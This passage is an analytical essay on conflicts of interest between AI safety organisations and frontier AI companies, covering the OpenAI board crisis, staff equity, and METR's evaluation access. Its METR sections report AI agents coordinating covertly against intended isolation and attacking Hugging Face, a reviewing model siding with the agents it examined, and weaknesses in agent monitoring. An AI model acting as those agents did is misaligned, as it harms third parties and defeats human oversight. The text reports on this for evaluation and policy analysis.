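The November 2023 crisis was a much harder test of whether people who worry about AI risk can control a company through its board. The six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit included Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had been a trustee of the EA charity Effective Ventures. On 17 November, they and two other directors, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid"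 with it, but gave no examples.

The directors had formal authority to dismiss Altman, since their nonprofit controlled the company and they had no duty to maximise investors' returns. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, soon offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

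People have explained the failure in several ways, each of which suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The board did not make its case | It gave staff and investors a vague reason and no warning | Prepare evidence that the board can publish before it acts |
| Employees had money at stake | They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion | Pay staff less in shares |
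| Microsoft could rebuild the company elsewhere | It supplied the computing power and offered the jobs | Avoid depending on one investor |
| The case against Altman was too weak | A law firm that OpenAI's board hired found that his conduct did not require his removal | Dismiss a leader only on stronger grounds |

In May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. If the directors had said this at once, some employees might have hesitated. But most staff knew and liked Altman, and they would have needed strong evidence to risk both their jobs and the share sale. The explanations are compatible, and a single episode cannot show which mattered most.

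The law firm's review found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. Many commentators had described the dismissal as an attempted takeover by effective altruists, and the directors' ties made their motives easier to attack. Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and after dismissing Altman, the board reportedly approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging the two companies. Employees who already suspected the directors of favouring a rival would have had more reason to do so.

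The crisis at OpenAI is strong evidence that a board seat gives less power than it appears to, because directors who dismiss a chief executive cannot stop hundreds of skilled employees from leaving in response. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same problem if the directors it appoints ever tried to remove a founder whom the staff admired. Legal power backed by an outside authority may be more durable, since two attorneys general later did more to preserve the OpenAI nonprofit's control than its own board had.

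### Investors who feared what they funded

Some donors to AI safety also bought shares in AI companies they worried about. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. About a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold Anthropic shares for at least $884 million in 2024. Mathews and Goldman note that the proceeds went towards repaying customers, so FTX's investment never paid for safety work.

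Tallinn has defended investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so their companies would exist without his investment. The returns increase what he can give away, and they are highest if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks AI safety will most need his money.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in work that he thought increased the risk of extinction. He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest that might bias what he thought and said about the company.

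Tallinn's argument is persuasive about the money, which other investors could have supplied, but a well-known safety donor's approval is much harder to replace. He accepts that having such donors as investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he is unsure. He says the risk of signalling approval gave him pause too, but it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined.

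Another weakness of his policy, which he acknowledges, is that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the profits might arrive too late if AI advances very fast. Anthropic's listing should ease this problem. It also means early investors who fund safety groups can now see every day how bad news about the company affects their wealth.

### Holden Karnofsky's move to Anthropic

Karnofsky has held roles at a funder, a think tank and two AI companies. In 2024 he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that he no longer did much grantmaking, and that his role in funding decisions needed to be clearer, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. At Carnegie he worked on pairing early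 detection of dangerous AI capabilities with commitments to pause until protections were ready.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mathews and Goldman found that the company had not announced the appointment, which became known after he updated his LinkedIn profile. A year later he led the revision that removed the company's general promise to pause even if other companies did not.

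Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky had disclosed that his wife owned a significant stake in the company and some shares in OpenAI. He objected when people inferred from his marriage that he must agree with Anthropic on a particular question. That inference is weak, since married people often disagree, but a person can have a conflict of interest whatever their views are. Karnofsky may have changed his mind about pausing because he learned from inside the company how promises to pause worked in practice, or because his work and family had made the company's reasons more persuasive to him. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and he may not be able to either.

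Stepping away from grantmaking before joining Anthropic was a sensible precaution, because it prevented him from directing grants while the company was paying him. But his former colleagues may still feel awkward about funding people who attack his new employer.

### Joe Carlsmith and the shares

When Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, he published an unusually full account of his reasons. He thinks that technology like Anthropic's has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined anyway, mainly because he thought he could help design Claude's character.

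Carlsmith considered several objections, including that Anthropic does more harm than good. He tentatively disagrees, since he thinks a frontier company can do valuable things that others cannot, such as sharing credible evidence of danger. He also thinks a person can do good inside a harmful organisation, so this objection was not decisive for him. Another was that too many safety researchers already work at Anthropic, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise it. He agreed that this was a real problem and that he was adding to it.

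He negotiated terms in advance to protect his freedom to write. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about other matters, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he lost this freedom in practice, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

The most pointed challenge to Carlsmith was about his shares. A reader asked why someone whose judgement might affect whether a model is considered safe to train or release should stand to lose a lot of money by calling it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and family, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. He also raised broader options, such as paying everyone at AI companies, or only safety staff, in cash.

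Another Anthropic employee replied that the value of their shares had almost no effect on their advice, and that they couldn't recall ever thinking about it when arguing for something costly to the company. A reader answered that people are often unaware of what influences them. The reader's argument is more convincing, because the agents in the auditing experiments greatly underestimated their own bias.

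The employee's stronger point was that colleagues, status and the pleasure of being well informed may bias someone more than shares do, and selling the shares would leave these pressures in place. Another commenter suggested that shares could help, because colleagues find a warning more persuasive when the person giving it will lose money too. That may work inside the company, but outsiders can't easily tell which conclusion would cost an employee money, so they have more reason to trust someone without a stake.

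Paying safety staff in cash instead of shares of equal value looks like the best of the options Carlsmith listed. It would remove a large financial stake in the company without making safety jobs pay less than others. Staff would still not be independent, because they would depend on the company for their salaries.

### Should career advisers send people to AI companies?

Decisions like Carlsmith's have a larger effect when an organisation encourages many people to make them. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* directs readers to free advice, job listings and career paths such as technical safety research, governance and security. People can follow some of these paths at a company, a nonprofit or a government agency.

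In 2024 critics asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. It kept listing OpenAI jobs that it thought were focused on safety or security and left out others. It said at the time that it judged each job separately instead of excluding whole companies, and that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. In 2025 critics complained that 80,000 Hours was still recommending Anthropic to talented engineers.

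Supporters of taking jobs at AI companies argue that safety research needs access to the most capable models, so many of the best opportunities are inside the companies. They add that people gain skills there that they can later use elsewhere, and that if cautious applicants stay away, the companies will hire people who care less about the risk.

Critics reply that a job can reduce risk and still help the company move faster. A researcher who makes a model more obedient may also make it easier to sell, and an adviser who looks only at the job description would miss that second effect. The advice also affects the wider movement, because each person who joins a company gives their friends in safety groups another reason to treat it leniently. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, concludes that the movement has become too close to the companies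 and that others should take the lead.

The advisers also have a secondary interest, because an organisation that has spent years sending people to a company would find it painful to conclude that the company does harm. An individual applicant can reasonably judge jobs one by one, but an organisation that advises thousands of people also needs to consider what happens when many of them take the same advice. The organisation could publish how many people it has helped into each company, and ask those who later left whether they would still recommend the job.

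### Leaving and staying

The argument over working at frontier companies reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who helped to train models, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, but did not call it fake. Coxon also thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

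Some coverage exaggerated how much he had seen at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years at the lab, but that was his total time at both companies. *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and feared it would compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but had not seen it do so. His warning is therefore better evidence about the pressures on the companies than about misconduct at Anthropic.

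He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. This makes it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value, a common charge against AI staff who warn of extinction. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Hubinger stayed at the company, and the two men seem to have disagreed much less about the size of the danger than about what a person inside a company should do about it.

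A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked others to follow Coxon. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he admits that motivated reasoning once led him to play down the danger of his own research. He grants that staff have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes give way to the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

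Bengio was also recruiting readers to work on AI that is safe by design, which is the aim of LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero has no shareholders, and his interest in hiring readers does not make his argument wrong, but they should allow for that interest as they would with a company's recruiter.

The case for staying depends on what an employee can change. Someone who can delay a release, report a bad test result or persuade the company to support a law may do more good inside than outside. But if managers politely ignore their objections, they give the company a safety-minded reputation and get little in return. Employees can easily drift from having influence to being ignored. One Anthropic employee tried to guard against this by writing down, before joining and at later points, what would make them quit, including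 a severe breach of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). They also resolved not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

Resignations can change the public debate, as Coxon's did when more than 100 million people saw his posts. But each further resignation would probably get less attention, and the company would lose another person who might have objected to a dangerous decision. Resigning together could have more force, because a company can replace one researcher far more easily than a whole team. The revolt at OpenAI showed how much power employees have when nearly all of them threaten to leave, although they used it to bring back a chief executive.

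Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many former colleagues want to do right but feel trapped in a race. He doubts that governments will be willing to slow the race while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier.

Moves like Benton's give evaluators knowledge they could hardly get any other way, but they also bring personal ties. Hubinger used to be Benton's manager, and METR's refusal to take company money does not cover friendships with the people whose work it examines. METR could assign Benton to other companies at first, but it would then lose some of the expertise it hired him for. An evaluator with several experienced staff can accept that loss more easily than one where only one person understands how the company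 works.

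## Access to models and confidential information

METR, the evaluator that Joe Benton joined, takes no money from AI companies and does not seem short of funds. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But its most important work still needs the companies' consent, because only they can let an outsider test unreleased models, see how staff use them, or question the engineers who know where the models have failed.

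Access to internal models matters because some of the worst accidents may happen before release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An evaluator that tested only public products would not have seen it.

Companies also let evaluators use their models for free. METR uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which companies charge for the text a model reads and writes). It could probably afford to pay for much of this. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 of free credits in their six-day inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, or 0.6% of what METR had just raised. But OpenAI also let them run the model ten times faster than at first and switched off filters that had blocked their work on hacking. Evaluators cannot count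 on being able to buy such permissions.

### How an engagement works

There is no standard contract for this kind of work, but METR's recent engagements have followed roughly the same steps.

1. The company and the evaluator agree on the questions, the dates, what the evaluator may see and what the company may remove from the published report.
2. The company provides models, documents and staff time. The evaluator can ask for more, but often cannot search the company's systems itself.
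3. The evaluator writes a private report for the company, which can include evidence that the public will never see.
4. The company removes information it considers confidential. Some agreements let the evaluator say that something is missing and whether it mattered.
5. The evaluator publishes what is left, unless the agreement gives the company a veto.

The first step largely determines the others. If an evaluator finds halfway through that the most worrying events happened a week after the agreed period ended, it can only ask the company to extend the period.

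Some duties continue after the engagement ends. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid broad remarks about which company is ahead. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model could reveal something. Anyone who holds trade secrets needs rules like these, but the rules leave some of the best-informed outsiders less free to speak than critics with no confidential information.

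### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the most ambitious test of this arrangement so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chains of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. The companies also shared private information about what their models could do, how fast the models were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a joint public one. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could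 not make those deployments very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months.

Outsiders could hardly have reached that conclusion from public models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that broad access let METR set limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. Access can also uncover specific weaknesses. In a separate exercise that the companies' rivals could not have carried out either, a METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor its agents.

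METR also gained more freedom to publish. It had done its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found. Some later arrangements required it to submit reports for approval. For the joint report, each company decided which of its private information METR could include, but none had the right to approve the report itself. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits in response.

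### What METR gave up

METR was unusually open about what it conceded for this access. A company could leave the pilot at any point before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. This can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join and two have a serious problem. If one of those two leaves silently, readers see one serious problem among nine companies (11%), although the true rate is 20%. Silent exits also remove one of the few kinds of pressure an evaluator can apply, the embarrassment of walking out while rivals stay.

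The companies could also remove or anonymise their own private information. METR disclosed these changes only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. It did not disclose the removal of some interesting supporting details. METR says that its need for good working relationships affected how it designed the pilot and led it to contest redactions only with fairly strong reasons.

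In the same passage, METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Any careful author drops such claims, so each omission may have been right. But if an evaluator drops weak criticisms more readily than weak compliments, its report will favour the companies even though every sentence in it is true. METR did not say whether it applied the same standard to flattering claims.

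METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it meant withholding the information that donors, job applicants and safety groups would most want when deciding whether one company deserves more trust than the others.

METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. That assurance carries some weight because METR volunteered the facts that make readers doubt it, but the main finding is better evidence of METR's independence, since it was unwelcome to all four companies and they could not stop METR from publishing it. METR seems to have given up mostly supporting details and comparisons between companies. For a legislator deciding whether to regulate the internal use of AI, the report was well worth that sacrifice, but someone who wants to know whether Anthropic monitors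 its agents better than Google does will learn little from it.

One critic said that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. That was probably true of the pilot, but companies may be starting to need evaluators more. After the summer's hacking incidents, they had more reason to want a credible outsider to examine them, and on 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access.

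METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. By 5 December, it had published further work on individual companies but listed no second report on the four companies among its main publications. The year was not over, so this does not show that the companies had refused.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist to investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. The attack grew out of a test of the agents' hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

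OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover, and it and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. It also left out the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either.

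Within those limits, OpenAI was quite generous. It had planned for two days on site but invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and noted gaps in the data. They had about 285 transcripts of agents' work for the first two visits and about 1,300 by the end, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. An evaluator can therefore gain some leverage by stating in a draft what it has not seen, because the company may prefer supplying the data to having the gap published.

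The terms still restricted what the public could read. The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some technical details to protect its intellectual property.

The investigators also depended on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis, because nobody could read all the transcripts in six days. About 5% of the agents in the incident were running on that same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. Wijk and colleagues reported these problems themselves and could not rule out that the model had sometimes misled them. More time, or a model from another company, might have reduced this risk.

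In a footnote, they also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they too stand by their conclusions. Their concern went beyond METR's own access, because if fewer companies invite investigators, the public will know less about the next accident. Holding back slightly could therefore serve the primary interest of reducing AI risk. But readers who want to know what happened in July cannot tell how much concern for future investigations softened the report.

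OpenAI has since said in its technical report that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. The investigators did not see that report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so their involvement is not an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also depend on company staff to answer their questions. Around 1 October 2026, five weeks after the inquiry's report came out, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) give the three researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them.

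| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the inquiry | The way Korbak communicated with METR |
| Mikita Balesni | OpenAI's investigation of the attack | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email |

Korbak says that OpenAI gave this reason only verbally and without details, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI had granted access to the inbox for recruiting work, and that its IT staff never acted on a request to remove that access. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

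OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. NPR reports that, according to OpenAI, all three had broken its policies more than once, and their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers.

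Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI has not published the specific violations. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and may be unable to describe those secrets in public. But OpenAI's remark to NPR suggests that contact with METR was at least part of its complaint, whereas Forlini found that the company did not link the dismissals to METR. METR declined to comment, which is weak evidence for either account because it would have had reason to stay silent whichever was true.

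The dismissals could make evaluation harder even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. Cautious employees may answer only the exact questions they are asked, but an evaluator that doesn't know what data exist needs them to volunteer information.

The worst fear in the letter had not come true by late October. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. The work may have been done before the dismissals, so it is only weak evidence that OpenAI's staff remain as open as before.

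### Deeper access at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a better test of whether evaluators lose access when they criticize a company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks of using AI to automate AI research. METR judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for a much longer study.

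That study lasted 11 weeks, from August to October. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

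The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety concern and also a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

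The access did reveal a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it believed in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary by Brinsa (2026), compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

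The public statement was defensible, but it left out an uncertainty that readers would have wanted to know about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it also said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. METR would have had much less evidence for saying so without access to the private version.

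An evaluator can have quite different rights in two engagements with the same company. In a smaller review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto the whole publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

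| METR's work | Could the company block publication? | Could it remove private information? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but it could withdraw silently | Yes, and METR flagged only removals it judged highly relevant |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | The published terms mention no veto | Yes, and METR could describe the scope and terms |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Yes, but it did not | Yes, but it did not |
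| Study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | The published terms mention no veto | Yes, and METR could say whether its findings depended on what was missing |

Anthropic's record is encouraging, because the company gave METR more access after METR publicly criticised it. But this evidence covers one company over a few months, and METR's criticism was about the quality of an argument. Nobody has seen how a company treats an evaluator whose report delays a major release.

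### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A company can also see an evaluator's test before its model takes it. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. At the time, leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark at about the same time. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems for it had not known. In January 2025, after a contractor complained publicly, it emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owned them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that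 Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and no public evidence shows that it trained on them. But a company could also use the problems to choose between several versions of a model, picking the one that does best on them. The released version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used a different version and more computing power in its own test, so the gap between the results does not prove cheating, but it shows why people wanted a result from someone other than the company.

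Epoch's main technical remedy was to withhold about 50 of the problems from OpenAI. If a model does much better on the problems the company has seen than on the hidden ones, that access has probably given it an advantage. This check can detect a large advantage but not a small one, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems would typically score between 13% and 37% on a set of 50 by chance. Epoch released a harder set later in 2025 and withheld a larger share of it, 20 of the 50 problems.

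Epoch AI also changed its disclosure rules, and its *Funders* page now includes a commitment to disclose all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. When Epoch chooses partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. The page lists OpenAI's role in developing FrontierMath, along with an audit of the benchmark's data and another FrontierMath project in 2026. It gives amounts for nearly all donations but not for work with companies, so readers still can't calculate how much of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI.

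Epoch's mistake was to accept a contract that hid its tie to OpenAI from the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems. Had they known, some might have refused to contribute or asked for more money. Later disclosure could still inform the benchmark's readers, but it came too late for the mathematicians to make that choice.

### Access guaranteed by law

If the law required companies to give evaluators access, companies could no longer punish criticism by shutting evaluators out. Plane crash investigators already work this way. The US National Transportation Safety Board has its own legal power to demand evidence. Manufacturers supply experts to help but cannot veto its report.

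The European Union has gone furthest in this direction. Its AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models offered in Europe, a power it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's voluntary code of practice commits signatories to use independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has refused.

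This right belongs to the Commission, so a nonprofit cannot use it to demand access. A nonprofit may get access if the Commission appoints it, and METR already has a paid contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The Act also excludes models that a company develops solely for scientific research, and most testing before a model reaches the market. METR's recent work has been most useful in these excluded areas. A company could argue that an internal prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face falls outside the Act.

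California requires much less. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

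SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside nonprofits, so an employee who tells METR more than the company has authorised would need some other protection, even if the company invited METR on site.

Evaluators with a legal right to a company's data would still depend on whoever appoints them, and on the company's engineers to explain the data. A government that wants its AI industry to grow might prefer lenient evaluators. Secrecy rules could also leave the public knowing less than it does now, because regulators often keep what they learn confidential, whereas METR insists on publishing something.

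The effect of a law requiring AI companies to admit an evaluator would depend heavily on who chooses the evaluator. Financial auditors have a legal right to see a listed company's books, but they still depend on the company that hires them. Evaluators could have the same problem if AI companies chose them. If a public body chose the evaluator and paid for the work with a levy on the industry, a company would have much less power over an evaluator that criticised it.

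## Public support, public silence and working from inside or outside

A safety group that takes nothing from a company can still help it, because people who trust the group may come to trust the company too. That trust is commercially useful to Anthropic. Nolan reports that hours before Anthropic's shares began trading, Daniela Amodei told an audience at the Nasdaq that the company differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture. Investors and job applicants can't easily check that claim, so many will look at how experts on AI risk treat the company.

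### How a group's reputation helps a company

Open praise is the most obvious way a safety group can help a company's reputation, but joint work can have the same effect, even if the group only meant to give technical advice. When Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy (RSP) in 2023, it thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for its expertise. METR's involvement probably made the policy more credible. But METR had no power to keep the policy in place, and Anthropic later dropped its general promise to pause. Shared events can also help a company. When its researcher sits on a panel with well-known critics, the audience may see the researcher as the critics' colleague with a different opinion, and forget that the critics are supposed to be checking the researcher's employer.

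Silence can help a company as much as praise. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has misled the public about a safety test. She knows a safety group has looked into it, and she believes the group would speak up 80% of the time if the company had misled the public, and never otherwise. If the group says nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 17%. But if a tie to the company means the group would speak up only 20% of the time, she should lower it only to about 44%. If she doesn't know about the tie, she will be far too reassured, even though nobody has told her anything false.

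A company can also damage a group associated with it, as FTX did when it collapsed and disgraced the effective altruism movement, which its founder had championed. Even a careful group may suffer. METR refuses money from AI companies, but Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a partisan attack on AI safety organisations, calls it Anthropic's "favored" evaluator.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of similar attacks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, in which social media accounts accused people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston found industry insiders and political groups spreading the accusation, but accepts that well-funded safety groups also deserve some scepticism. He runs one himself, the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies.

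Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives a strong reply to the accusation. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. He also notes that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The survey is the better evidence because most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation. The reply would be much weaker if most experts on AI risk came to depend on the companies.

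### The MisAnthropic Statement

The sharpest public break between safety groups and Anthropic came on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, with the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The three-sentence statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It ends by denying that Anthropic is a safe AI company and urging readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

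The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that CAIS "joined" a coalition, but its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), says that CAIS led the statement. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

The signatories include Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics. The leaders of several safety groups also signed, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, signed as well. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all see a threat in a company that comes to believe everyone will be better off if it dominates.

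Such a broad coalition is hard to dismiss as one faction, but its members may mean different things by the words they signed. Constantin reports that CAIS accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Accelerationists usually complain that Anthropic wants too much regulation. Both can agree that its lobbying is "self-serving", although each would strongly oppose a law that satisfied the other. Some signatories also work for companies that compete with Anthropic or would gain from looser rules, so they have secondary interests of their own.

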